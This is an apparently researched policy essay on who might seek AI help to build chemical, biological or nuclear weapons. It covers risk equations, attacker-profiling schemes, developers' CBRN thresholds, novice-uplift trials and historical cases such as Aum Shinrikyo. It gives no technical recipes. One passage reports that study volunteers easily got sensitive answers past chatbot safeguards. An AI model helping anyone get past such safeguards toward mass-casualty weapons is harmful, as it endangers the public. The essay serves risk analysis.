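# Who would seek AI help to build mass-casualty weapons, and what would prompt them

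## What a threat model of possible attackers contains

Since 2023, AI companies and government institutes have tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Most of these tests examine what information the model has, what it will explain, and how much better a volunteer does at a task with its help. They leave open who would ask an AI system to help build a mass-casualty weapon, one able to kill or injure very many people at once.

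A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm, why, by what route and with what chance of success. AI policy needs such accounts because companies now make expensive safeguards depend on whether their systems have particular abilities. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls these abilities tripwires and asks that each connect to a plausible threat model, in which an AI system with the ability and no safeguards would add to the risks society already faces. Writing in December 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, he noted that the companies had published their tripwires without explaining how they chose them. Few people were then doing threat modelling for AI, and none of the work behind his own six candidate tripwires had led to an in-depth public report.

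A threat model has to consider how many people would attempt an attack, which a capability test doesn't measure. Karnofsky's earlier essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes an experiment that would be too dangerous to run. Experimenters would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with some time and money but no deep expertise, tell them to produce and release a particular weapon, give them the AI system, and compare them with a control group that lacks it. Researchers use harmless stand-in tasks instead. Even if the experiment could be run, it would measure only the chance of success given an attempt, because the experimenter would have supplied the intent by telling everyone to try. The result would be the same in a world with ten thousand would-be attackers as in a world with none.

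### Risk, threat and the chain that leads to an attack

National security analysts have a standard way of breaking risk into parts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, gives it as:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that open a path to harm. Vulnerability is weakness in whatever they might attack. Consequence is the harm that follows, including how it spreads and how people respond. The three can move separately: mass vaccination cut the risk from polio by making populations less vulnerable, although the virus still exists. The report then splits threat itself:

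Threat = Intent × Capability

Because the equation multiplies the two factors, the threat is zero if either factor is zero. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) *Risk Lexicon* (2010) likewise defines a threat as having both the intent and the capability to do harm, while an adversary may have only the intent. Its entry on vulnerability, which the IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)* reproduces, gives the common measure for a deliberate act as the likelihood that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it. Karnofsky's ideal test would measure something close to this, so it would leave much of the equation unmeasured.

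The arithmetic is only a rough guide. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called the three-part scheme "philosophically suitable" for breaking down risk, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that it is a heuristic because the factors are not independent. Attackers adapt to defences, for example. A more specific worry with AI is that intent and capability can reinforce each other. Someone who believes a weapon is out of reach may never think seriously about it. If that person learns that an expert adviser is available for the price of a subscription, their intent may grow along with their capability. An analyst who raises capability but holds intent fixed will miss those people.

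Intent also has a history, and most published accounts begin after it. DHS defines an attack path as the steps an adversary takes to plan, prepare for and carry out an attack; the adversary is there from the start. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the evidence on AI and biological weapons, describe a "biorisk chain" that runs from an actor's malicious or misguided intention, through several technical stages, to a release. They complain, fairly, that studies of AI had concentrated on access to information, an early stage, and they ask for analysis of the whole chain. Yet even their whole chain opens with an intention already in place. A model of attackers has to go further back. Its links are these:

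- **A population.** Everyone who could in principle act, such as the users of a chatbot or the adults of a country. AI developers mostly describe the attackers they worry about by skill ("a non-expert").
- **A motive for mass killing.** Very few people have a lasting reason to want large numbers of others dead.
- **The choice of a weapon.** Someone with that motive may settle on guns, a vehicle or explosives and never consider a CBRN weapon.
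- **A trigger.** Something happens after which the person begins to act.
- **Pursuit.** The person takes material steps towards getting the weapon, beyond talk or curiosity.
- **A request to an AI system.** The person asks for help, and the system gives it, refuses, or gives bad advice.
- **Success or failure.**

Leaving the AI system aside for a moment, the expected number of successful attacks over some period is a product of conditional chances:

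successes = population × P(motive) × P(weapon, given motive) × P(pursuit, given both) × P(success, given pursuit)

The trigger is part of the third of these probabilities, and help from an AI system mainly affects the last. The word "given" matters because an analyst needs to know what share of the people who already want to kill on that scale would choose a biological weapon. The share among all people is of little use, since the preferences of the two groups may be quite different. A numerical estimate, as in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, requires figures for probabilities like these or for some cruder version of them.

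Real cases will not always follow this order. A person may question a chatbot out of morbid curiosity long before choosing a weapon, and the answers may influence that choice. Someone who fails with one weapon may go back and choose another.

### Motive, intent, trigger and enabling condition

Someone who asks why an attack happened may be asking for any of four things, and a made-up example without a weapon helps distinguish them.

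A man believes that the owner of the furniture company he works for cheated him out of a share in the business, and he wants the owner to suffer for it. That is his motive, a lasting reason for wanting a harm, but for eight years he does nothing about it. Then the company dismisses him, and within a week he has started to plan. The dismissal is the trigger, the event after which a person who already has a motive begins to act on it. When he decides to go in on Sunday night and smash everything in the showroom, he has intent, a decision to bring about a particular harm by a particular means. He can get in because nobody asked for his keys back. The keys are an enabling condition, something that makes the attempt possible without giving him a reason to make it.

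Removing one element at a time shows what each contributes. Without the dismissal, he might have held the grudge until he retired and never acted on it. Without the keys, he still has the grudge and the plan, and he may look for a window. Without the grudge, the dismissal and the keys are harmless, as they are for nearly everyone who loses a job and forgets to return a key. This is a matter of base rates, meaning how common something is in a population before anything is known about a particular case. The keys and the dismissal look like warning signs after the showroom is wrecked, but beforehand they apply to hundreds of people, almost none of whom will ever do any harm.

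The release of a capable AI system could both enable an attack and trigger one. It gives nobody a reason to kill, but if a person has wanted for years to commit mass murder and has always thought it beyond him, news that an AI system can coach a beginner might prompt him to act. An analyst has to say which role AI is supposed to play, because the two require different evidence. Tests of the system bear on what it enables, while only the histories of actual people can show what prompts them to act.

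### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success that AI gives over what was already available. Peppin and colleagues illustrate this comparison with two early exercises. In 2023 one research team had small groups of students with no scientific training use chatbots to plan a biological attack. The team took the results as a sign of danger, but no group worked without a chatbot, so nobody could tell how well the students would have done with an ordinary internet search. RAND, a US research institute, then randomly assigned 45 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. That finding is as out of date as the chatbots tested, but studies still need a baseline. RAND's participants were researchers playing the part of attackers, so their intent, too, came from the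 study.

An average uplift across all users says almost nothing about risk. For any group of people, the attacks that AI adds by improving their chances are:

added successes = number of people × share who attempt × rise in chance of success

A small gain in ability among people who will attempt an attack can matter more than a large gain among people who never will. In an invented example, AI raises the ability of a million law-abiding users to make a weapon by fifty percentage points. None of them will ever try, so this adds 1,000,000 × 0 × 0.5 = 0 successful attacks. AI also raises the chance of success from 2 to 5 per cent for twenty determined people, half of whom will make an attempt in a given decade. This adds 20 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.3 successful attacks in the decade. A trial of ordinary size would probably fail to detect this three-point gain, though any trial would detect the fifty-point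 one.

AI adds more expected successes if it also changes who tries. If the prospect of help raises the share who try from half to three quarters, expected successes rise from 0.2 without AI to 0.75 with it. That increase of 0.55 is nearly double the earlier figure. No test of the AI system could have revealed the extra part, because it comes entirely from people's decisions. Some of those people would otherwise have used another weapon, so the comparison should also count the deaths that weapon would have caused.

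### The two-groups argument

Much of the concern about AI and biological weapons rests on a short argument in an appendix to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay. Few people know how to make any particular chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still both know how and would want to. If an AI system could give anyone with access to it the help of a human expert, the number of people able to deploy such a weapon would multiply, which in DHS's terms means that AI would turn adversaries into threats.

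*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to analyse catastrophes that have not yet happened, restates this as a claim that there is "little to no overlap" between people who know how to make a bioweapon and people who wish to make and use one. AI could close the gap by letting the second group acquire the skills of the first. This version is simpler and stronger than Karnofsky's. He allows for a small overlap, so some skilled and willing people exist already, and AI might help them too. He also writes of access to an adviser, which is less than acquiring a skill, because a novice with a good adviser still has to do the work himself.

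Rough arithmetic shows why the argument is persuasive. Karnofsky cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble viruses of one particular kind. (Peppin and colleagues use the same figure more loosely, for people with the necessary skills and access to materials.) Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would like to use such a weapon, and that skill and desire are unrelated. We would then expect 0.03 such people among the 30,000 experts, so probably none, and 8,000 among the world's eight billion people. If AI brought the weapon within reach of just one in a thousand of those 8,000, eight people would have both the desire and the ability to use it. The one-in-a-million rate is made up, and these results scale with it.

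The argument is about individuals and small groups. A government that wants a weapon has long been able to hire people who know how to make one. Karnofsky gives state programmes a separate tripwire because he thinks AI could raise a middling programme to the level of a top team, and working with AI could be easier and less risky than recruiting leading scientists into a secret project.

For everyone else the conclusion depends on several premises, not all of them stated, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

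The claim that few people can make these weapons is about skills, so the relevant evidence includes counts of trained people, records of past weapons programmes, and practitioners' judgement about which steps are hard. Karnofsky acknowledges that experts dispute how difficult biological weapons are to make, and that the share of people able to make a chemical weapon is probably higher.

The claim that some people want to use mass-casualty weapons is about motive, so the evidence for it comes from case histories, court records and extremists' writings rather than laboratory tests. Karnofsky points to terrorists who have tried, including Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that put great effort and expense into chemical and biological projects.

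The small overlap is a separate claim because it does not follow from the other two. Biographies of known attackers, and of trained scientists who turned to violence, could support or undermine it, and might also explain it. The overlap may be small only because both groups are small. Or long training may hold people back by giving them colleagues who would notice and a career to lose. If so, someone who gets the expertise from an AI system gets it without that restraint.

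Another assumption is that people willing to build these weapons are held back by a lack of expertise. They may also lack money, materials, a place to work, patience or the ability to keep a secret. Studies of failed attempts would help test this assumption, as would checks on how well controls over materials work. Karnofsky concedes that strict enough controls could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice.

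Testing has focused on whether AI can replace the expert. This requires that a remote adviser can guide a novice through the work, and that the AI system is as good as that adviser. Karnofsky proposes testing the first claim without AI, by having human experts coach novices through a harmless task over a messaging service and comparing them with novices who have no coach. Controlled trials with and without an AI system are relevant to the second.

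Finally, people willing to carry out such an attack must trust a chatbot enough to ask it for help, get past its refusals, recognise bad advice and keep going for months. Karnofsky assumes much of this when he writes of what AI could give "any determined user". Evidence would have to come from AI companies' records of what people request, chat logs that emerge in prosecutions, and tests of how reliably the systems refuse.

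## Sorting attackers by skill, resources and organisation

Karnofsky's "any determined user" could be a teenager with a laptop or a doctoral student with access to a university laboratory, and an AI system would help them in very different ways. Most published work accounts for this by sorting attackers by their knowledge, money, equipment and numbers. This method is popular because researchers can't recruit volunteers who want to commit mass murder, but they can recruit volunteers with a particular degree and look up what a laboratory costs.

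The simplest version is a ladder. GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, uses one with five steps in its report on AI and bioterrorism:

| Step | People | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic set-up at home | $10,000–$1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5, with PhDs in a relevant field | Possibly a university's | $10,000–$1 million |
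| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million–$100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs, perhaps with state ties | Purpose-built | $10 million–$1 billion |
| Highly capable group | World-class team, probably with state ties | State of the art | $100 million–$10 billion |

GovAI then concentrates on individuals and groups of up to five, partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could raise their chances the most. That is a good reason to study them, but they are not necessarily the most likely attackers.

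The choice of step matters a great deal, as GovAI's central estimates show. GovAI estimates that about 150,000 people have PhDs in laboratory biology and that a fifth of them could make a virus in a laboratory. About 20 million have bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 1 per cent of them could. GovAI guesses that, in a given year, 0.3 per million of the capable PhDs and 0.03 per million of the capable bachelor's graduates would try, which gives 0.009 attempts a year by the PhDs and 0.006 by the bachelor's graduates. If AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, GovAI's figures give 0.018 attempts a year by the PhDs and 0.132 by the bachelor's graduates. The 22-fold rise for the bachelor's graduates combines an elevenfold increase in how many could do the work with a doubling in the share GovAI assumes would try. A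 laboratory trial could in principle check the elevenfold increase, but not the doubling, which is a judgement about people's intentions.

### Six attributes in place of one ladder

A ladder works best if skill, staff, equipment and money rise together, but they often don't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) scores them separately. Zhang wrote the paper as a master's project at Tsinghua University, mainly for developers of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and alter. These developers can't recall a model after release, so they have to think about attackers beforehand. Zhang wants them to fill in an attacker profile with six attributes before they run a test, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data.

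Technical sophistication means skill with AI systems. The lowest of its five tiers is typing questions into an ordinary chatbot. People in higher tiers run a model on their own machines, build automated workflows around it, or retrain it, and those at the top do things with AI that nobody had thought possible. Prior domain knowledge is what a person knows about biology, chemistry or another relevant field without AI. Its tiers separate people who can follow written instructions from people who can work out why an experiment failed. Zhang draws on research into tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and cannot fully write down. AI may fill gaps for a beginner, while an expert would use it more as a colleague.

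Organisational capacity ranges from one to four people who do everything themselves to institutions of a hundred or more that retain their knowledge when any member leaves. In between are groups with an informal leader, then groups with defined roles. Zhang took most of these divisions from a study of how 254 terrorist groups organised themselves. The reasoning is that a bigger organisation can divide the work, recover from failure and try several things in parallel.

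Two further attributes, operational infrastructure and financial capacity, are easy to confuse. The first covers what an actor can already use, and the second covers what the actor could buy. Infrastructure has only four tiers: resources anyone can get, restricted resources that someone else controls (such as a university laboratory), the actor's own facilities, and large-scale facilities. The financial tiers start below $1,000 and end above $10 million. Zhang based them on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and Aum Shinrikyo's programme to make the nerve agent sarin cost about $69 million.

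Time horizon, the sixth attribute, is how long an actor pursues the harmful objective, including preparation. It ranges from less than a day to more than six months. For physical attacks, Zhang relies on an American database of terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016. Only 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable dates. About a quarter of those plots took 20 days or less, and about another quarter took more than 285 days. Zhang sensibly treats these figures as a rough proxy, since terrorism cases in general may be a poor guide to how long people work on a CBRN weapon.

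Zhang fills in two profiles. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone and can use a shared university laboratory. The second, from cybercrime, is a group of five people who want money.

| Attribute | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Intermediate (2 of 5) | Advanced (3 of 5) |
| Prior domain knowledge | Educated (3 of 5) | Aware (2 of 5) |
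| Organisational capacity | Siloed (1 of 5) | Group (2 of 5) |
| Operational infrastructure | Privileged (2 of 4) | Dedicated (3 of 4) |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 (1 of 5) | $50,000–$1 million (3 of 5) |
| Time horizon | One to six months (4 of 5) | One day to one week (2 of 5) |

The researcher and the criminals need different tests, even though both could be called "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the subject, so Zhang suggests testing whether an AI system helps with planning and logistics, using participants with PhDs. The criminals know little about their target, so a test for them should measure how fast the system fills in the missing knowledge over several sessions. The researcher also doesn't fit properly on GovAI's ladder, where even attackers on the lowest step have at least $10,000.

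Scoring attackers is harder than it looks from the table. Zhang puts the researcher in the Intermediate tier but describes someone with little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the paper's definition of Basic. Zhang also scores the criminals as if they owned their infrastructure, although they rent it. These are small errors in a useful scheme, but if its inventor has trouble applying it consistently, someone should test whether several analysts score the same description alike.

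### What a profile of capacities leaves out

Zhang states that the attributes are capacities that would help an adversary use AI to cause harm, so motive is not among them. Motive appears only in the text around the profiles, which describes the researcher as "ideologically committed" and the criminals as wanting money.

Without the word "radicalised", the first profile describes a person with graduate training in microbiology who works alone in a shared laboratory, has very little money and has worked on one project for several months. Many doctoral students working on a thesis fit that description. Of the six attributes, only time horizon refers to a harmful objective, and it assumes the person already has one.

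Leaving out motive hardly matters when designing a laboratory test, because a volunteer's politics don't affect his lab skills and a developer can't observe a stranger's motives anyway. It matters a good deal when estimating risk. The tiers allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 profiles, and the scheme doesn't specify which of them describe anybody who would attack. The criminal group outscores the researcher on four of the six attributes, but people who want money have little use for an epidemic. Motive can also change the scores themselves, because it partly determines how long someone keeps trying, how much of his savings he spends and whether he dares to recruit a partner.

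Zhang designed the scheme so that others could add attributes, but motive would fit awkwardly because every existing attribute runs from less capable to more capable, and motives have no such order. An analyst would need to describe the attacker's reasons separately, and then find evidence about which reasons go with which capabilities.

### The attackers that AI developers have in mind

Zhang also read the safety policies of the twelve leading developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. These policies set out each company's tripwires and the safeguards that go with them. Zhang copied out every description of an attacker in the parts on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

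Several companies describe attackers by education. Amazon worries about "a non-subject matter expert" and G42 about someone "with only introductory biology experience", while Microsoft distinguishes people with a general science education from experts with PhD-level training. Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 mentions "low to medium resourced actors". Meta's policy of April 2026 covers a wider range, from small cells of people with low or moderate skill to a well-resourced group of highly skilled people. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. Magic, a smaller company, gives the fullest description, but for cyberattacks. Its attacker is a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing.

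Zhang mainly complains that testers can't tell whom to recruit from words like "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review with contributors from some 30 countries, likewise found that companies' policies define risk tiers and thresholds differently. Major developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no description of attackers, although they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

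Zhang counts "terrorists", a term in OpenAI's policy, among the uninformative labels. It is uninformative for recruiting test participants, but it is one of the few terms in the survey that give any hint of why somebody would attack. Testers can easily recruit people with an "undergraduate STEM degree", but that label gives no hint of motive and describes millions of people who will never hurt anyone.

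Policies with two levels often match a weaker attacker with a known weapon and a stronger attacker with a new one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, quotes Microsoft's highest CBRN threshold, which combines the two. A model crosses it by making a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled actor, or by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The review gave Microsoft's policy no marks on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. This kind of threshold specifies a type of attacker but includes no estimate of how many such people exist or how likely they are to try.

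OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is based on how much a model helps novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes the definition, under which a model reaches the threshold if it gives anyone with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That definition dates from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a further document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

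### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has changed its wording since Zhang's survey. It now calls its two chemical and biological threat models CB-1 and CB-2, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives the thresholds for both.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The weapon does not have to be new. The assumed attacker is an individual or small team that mainly lacks knowledge.

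CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The attacker is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. It has almost everything it needs except a particular kind of specialist, of whom Anthropic thinks there may be only hundreds in the world. A model reaches CB-2 when it can replace that specialist, so that the team could complete the whole project without recruiting one. Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023.

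In Zhang's terms, CB-1 specifies the attacker's knowledge and, roughly, the size of the group, while CB-2 specifies knowledge and money. Neither specifies how long the attackers would persist, although a team that gives up after a month is a very different threat from one that works for five years. The assumed attacker also affects how strong the safeguards must be. At CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. At CB-2, the safeguards should hold even against attackers with ample money and staff, including any who try to steal the model.

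The attacker in the higher threshold has changed more than once. According to Anthropic's log of revisions (2026), the March 2025 version concerned moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026, a model would reach the threshold by significantly helping, for example, a "moderately resourced expert-backed" team. Anthropic adopted the present wording in May. Its *Claude Opus 4.8 System Card*, a safety report on one of its models, calls the May change a clarification, but according to the log the change "revises" the threshold.

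Critics on the forum LessWrong preferred the second description. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, because help of any other kind no longer counts and Anthropic presumes that the missing specialist is the only obstacle. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* also concludes that the change made the threshold harder to reach. They are right that it now requires more help, since replacing a world-leading specialist is much more than helping a team significantly. But the new threshold is not strictly harder to reach, because it requires only damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old wording required far more.

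The dispute matters in practice because the same model can look safe or worrying depending on which attackers its testers consider. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 would give limited help with new weapons to attackers who could not already develop them, but was uncertain how much it might speed up the work of those who already had the expertise.

### Two studies of novices

Two 2026 studies show how much results depend on who takes part and what they are asked to do. Both used beginners, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

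Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory with 153 novices. Some had AI systems, and the others had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent judges decide who succeeded. The few earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. In this one, 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

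With groups of about equal size, those percentages amount to four people against five. A rough calculation from such small numbers suggests that AI might have done anything from cutting the completion rate by three quarters to nearly tripling it. Completing a whole sequence is also a hard standard to meet. In a hypothetical five-step sequence, a person with a 55 per cent chance at each step would finish about 5 per cent of the time, and raising each chance to 60 per cent would increase that to only about 8 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI systems of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

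Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the sets, the researchers could also compare them with experts who had the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI did better on three.

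Both results can be true, because the computer study tested only written answers, while laboratory work also requires people to notice when something looks odd and then do the next step by hand. A developer who used only the computer study would conclude that AI can close much of the gap between a beginner and an expert, while one who used only the laboratory trial might conclude that AI had hardly narrowed it. For a policy about someone "with a basic technical background" who wants to make a weapon, the laboratory trial is closer to the task, but both studies tested AI systems from 2025, and today's are considerably more capable.

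Another surprising result of the computer study was that the AI systems working alone often beat the novices using them, who were evidently not getting the best out of the systems. In James Zhang's scheme, the novices lacked technical sophistication, so a study of people new to chatbots may understate what a practised user could do. Attackers might be new to chatbots or practised with them.

Neither study measures how much AI helps an expert. The experts in the computer study worked without AI and served only as a baseline for the novices. The studies therefore don't resolve Anthropic's uncertainty about attackers who already have the expertise, and they don't cover James Zhang's graduate researcher either. Experts might gain little because they already know the answers, or a lot because they can tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

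The participants also had no wish to hurt anyone. Nearly 90 per cent of those in the computer study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the systems' safeguards, but they were volunteers with nothing to hide. A person with a real plan might be too frightened of discovery to ask the same question, or might spend months looking for another way to ask it. The organisers of the laboratory trial supplied the place and the task, so the trial cannot show how many people would carry on alone and in secret after each failure.

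## Who has tried to obtain these weapons

Analysts infer who future attackers might be largely from court files, police statements and news reports about people who have tried to get a CBRN weapon. The biggest public collection of such cases is the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, compiled by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It covers people and groups who were not acting for a government. GovAI used the database to estimate how often people who try to get such a weapon succeed. The rows for "everyone else" below were calculated by subtraction from GovAI's figures.

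| | Attempts | Weapon obtained | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Everyone else | 499 | 242 | 48% |
| Biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Biological agents, individuals | 48 | 10 | 21% |
| Biological agents, everyone else | 82 | 16 | 20% |

Individuals succeeded about half as often as everyone else, partly because they more often tried for biological agents, which few people succeed with. Biological agents account for 59 per cent of individuals' attempts but only 16 per cent of everyone else's. Among those who tried for a biological agent, individuals succeeded as often as everyone else. Ten successes are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that working alone is a particular disadvantage.

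### What the database counts

The 581 attempts in the data range from actual attacks to groups merely discussing whether to seek a CBRN weapon, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine. Entries that record only discussion involve no material step towards a weapon, and leaving them out would raise the success rate.

"Obtained" also covers weapons that can't start an epidemic. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), START's own account of its data, found that about half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and which don't spread from person to person. Every biological attack or attempted attack since 2011 has used a toxin. The ten successes by individuals are therefore weak precedents for the scenario that GovAI models, in which one person or a very small group starts an epidemic, something nobody is known to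 have done.

Each entry is an event, so one active group can account for dozens of entries. START's researchers found 24 events in China over 35 years, and 22 of them came from one announcement about one group in 1998. Religious cults account for 27 attacks or attempts, the same number as Japan, which suggests that Aum Shinrikyo was responsible for nearly all of them. A success rate calculated from these data gives a prolific group far more weight than a person who tried once and gave up.

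By mid-2024 the database had grown to 593 events, of which Binder counts 284 as attacks or attempted attacks. (This is a different measure from GovAI's 263, since a group may obtain a weapon and never use it.) Chemical agents featured in 83.5 per cent of the attacks and biological agents in only 28. At least 43 per cent of the attacks took place during insurgencies in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. Over the whole period, START knows of 546 people killed by the weapons and at least 5,845 injured. The typical entry is therefore an armed group using a crude chemical weapon, often in a war, rather than the lone biologist described in most writing about AI.

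The number of events has mostly fallen since about 2000, and no year after 2017 had more than ten. Researchers often learn of cases years late, so the most recent counts will probably rise. The data also end too early to show much about the effect of AI.

### Why failures and secrets go missing

GovAI warns that the database probably over-represents successes, because an attack is easier to notice than a plan that came to nothing. If START had found every success but only half of the failures, the true number of failures would be 636 instead of 318, and the true success rate would be 29 per cent instead of 45.

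All 22 events in the database that involve anti-abortion extremists are attacks. Other people with this motive probably made plans and dropped them without any newspaper reporting it. By contrast, only 2 of the 22 events involving right-wing extremists got as far as an attack or attempt, perhaps because police had informants among them.

In at least 12 of the 32 abandoned CBRN plots that START knows of, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. Binder suspects that some other people who carried out bombings or shootings had first considered a CBRN weapon. Investigators of a bombing have little reason to look for ideas the bomber gave up.

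Lone actors may be the hardest to count. GovAI cites research by Smith and colleagues in which lone terrorists averaged about 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and arrest, compared with about 370 for groups. These averages exclude anyone who was never arrested.

The record also overrepresents the United States. START uses only public sources and doesn't interview investigators or offenders. Its companion database places 187 of its 541 individual offenders in the United States, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of American courts. Older collections had worse faults. START says most of them treated every source as equally reliable and made little effort to check whether an event had happened.

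Even with these corrections, the database could not be used to count the people with the motive, because it omits those who wanted a weapon but took no step that anyone noticed.

### A century of biological cases

START's event database mostly leaves out people with purely criminal or personal motives, an omission that matters for biological weapons. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) tried to find every case since 1900 in which someone outside an open state programme used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. His February 2001 revision, which covers cases through the end of 2000, examines 269 allegations and confirms 180 that did not involve a government.

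| | Terrorist | Criminal | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired and used | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| All confirmed cases | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

Three-quarters of the confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes. GovAI calculates its alternative success rate of 57 per cent from the terrorist column. Removing the 13 threats and hoaxes leaves 14 cases, and the terrorists acquired an agent in 8 of them. GovAI treats this rate as an overestimate for the same reason it distrusts the 45 per cent figure.

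All ten people known to have died in these cases were victims of criminals. Carus found 43 cases with a lone perpetrator. He classed 37 of them as criminal and could not classify the other six, so he confirmed no lone terrorist with a biological agent in a hundred years, although he did not know how many people took part in 19 of the terrorist cases. The lone perpetrators were still quite capable, acquiring an agent in 19 of the 43 cases and using it in 12.

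Carus saw an "explosion of interest" in the 1990s, when 153 of the 180 cases occurred. Some of that rise is probably real, but in 94 of those cases he could not tell whether the perpetrator was a terrorist or a criminal, and most of those 94 were anthrax hoaxes. Recent cases are also easier to find than old ones.

### Four cases

The attackers in the best-known cases had quite different aims. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had a large commune in Wasco County, Oregon, and were at odds with their neighbours. Some of the commune's leaders planned to win control of the county government by making local people too ill to vote. A nurse in the group developed its biological capability with help from a trained laboratory technician. That September they gave an estimated 751 people food poisoning and put about 45 in hospital, but nobody died, and they did not repeat the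 attack on election day. Carus calls it the only act of bioterrorism in his survey with verified illness. Officials thought the outbreak was natural for about a year, until the guru fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. If the commune had stayed united, this case might also be missing from the record.

According to Carus, the cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to murder large numbers of people as part of an effort to seize control of Japan. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that the end of the world was near. The cult had wealth, thousands of followers and a group of trained scientists.

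- **February 1990.** Asahara and 24 followers stand for parliament and lose badly.
- **Spring 1990.** The cult makes its first attempts to spread a biological agent. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.
- **October 1992.** Asahara leads a party to Zaire, officially on a medical mission. Investigators later suspect that he was looking for a deadly virus.
- **Summer 1993.** Further biological attacks in Tokyo fail. The cult has by now begun work on chemical weapons.
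- **Late 1993.** The cult tries to kill the leader of a rival religious movement with a nerve agent and fails.
- **27 June 1994.** It releases sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where judges are hearing a land dispute against it. Eight people die, one of them years later. The police at first suspect a local resident.
- **1 January 1995.** A newspaper reports traces of a nerve agent near the cult's compound. The cult starts destroying its stocks.
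- **20 March 1995.** Expecting police raids, the cult attacks the Tokyo subway with sarin. At least 13 people die and thousands seek treatment.
- **22 March 1995.** The police raid the cult's premises. They arrest Asahara in May.

Analysts draw opposite lessons from this history. Some find it reassuring that a rich group with trained staff worked on biological weapons for years and, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody with them. Carus cautions that too little is known about the work to say why it failed. If it failed because of a few mistakes that a good adviser would have caught, the case is much less reassuring now that AI systems exist than it was in 1995. Others worry about detection, because the cult made repeated attempts over nearly five years before the police moved against it. Carus says that American intelligence had ignored it altogether.

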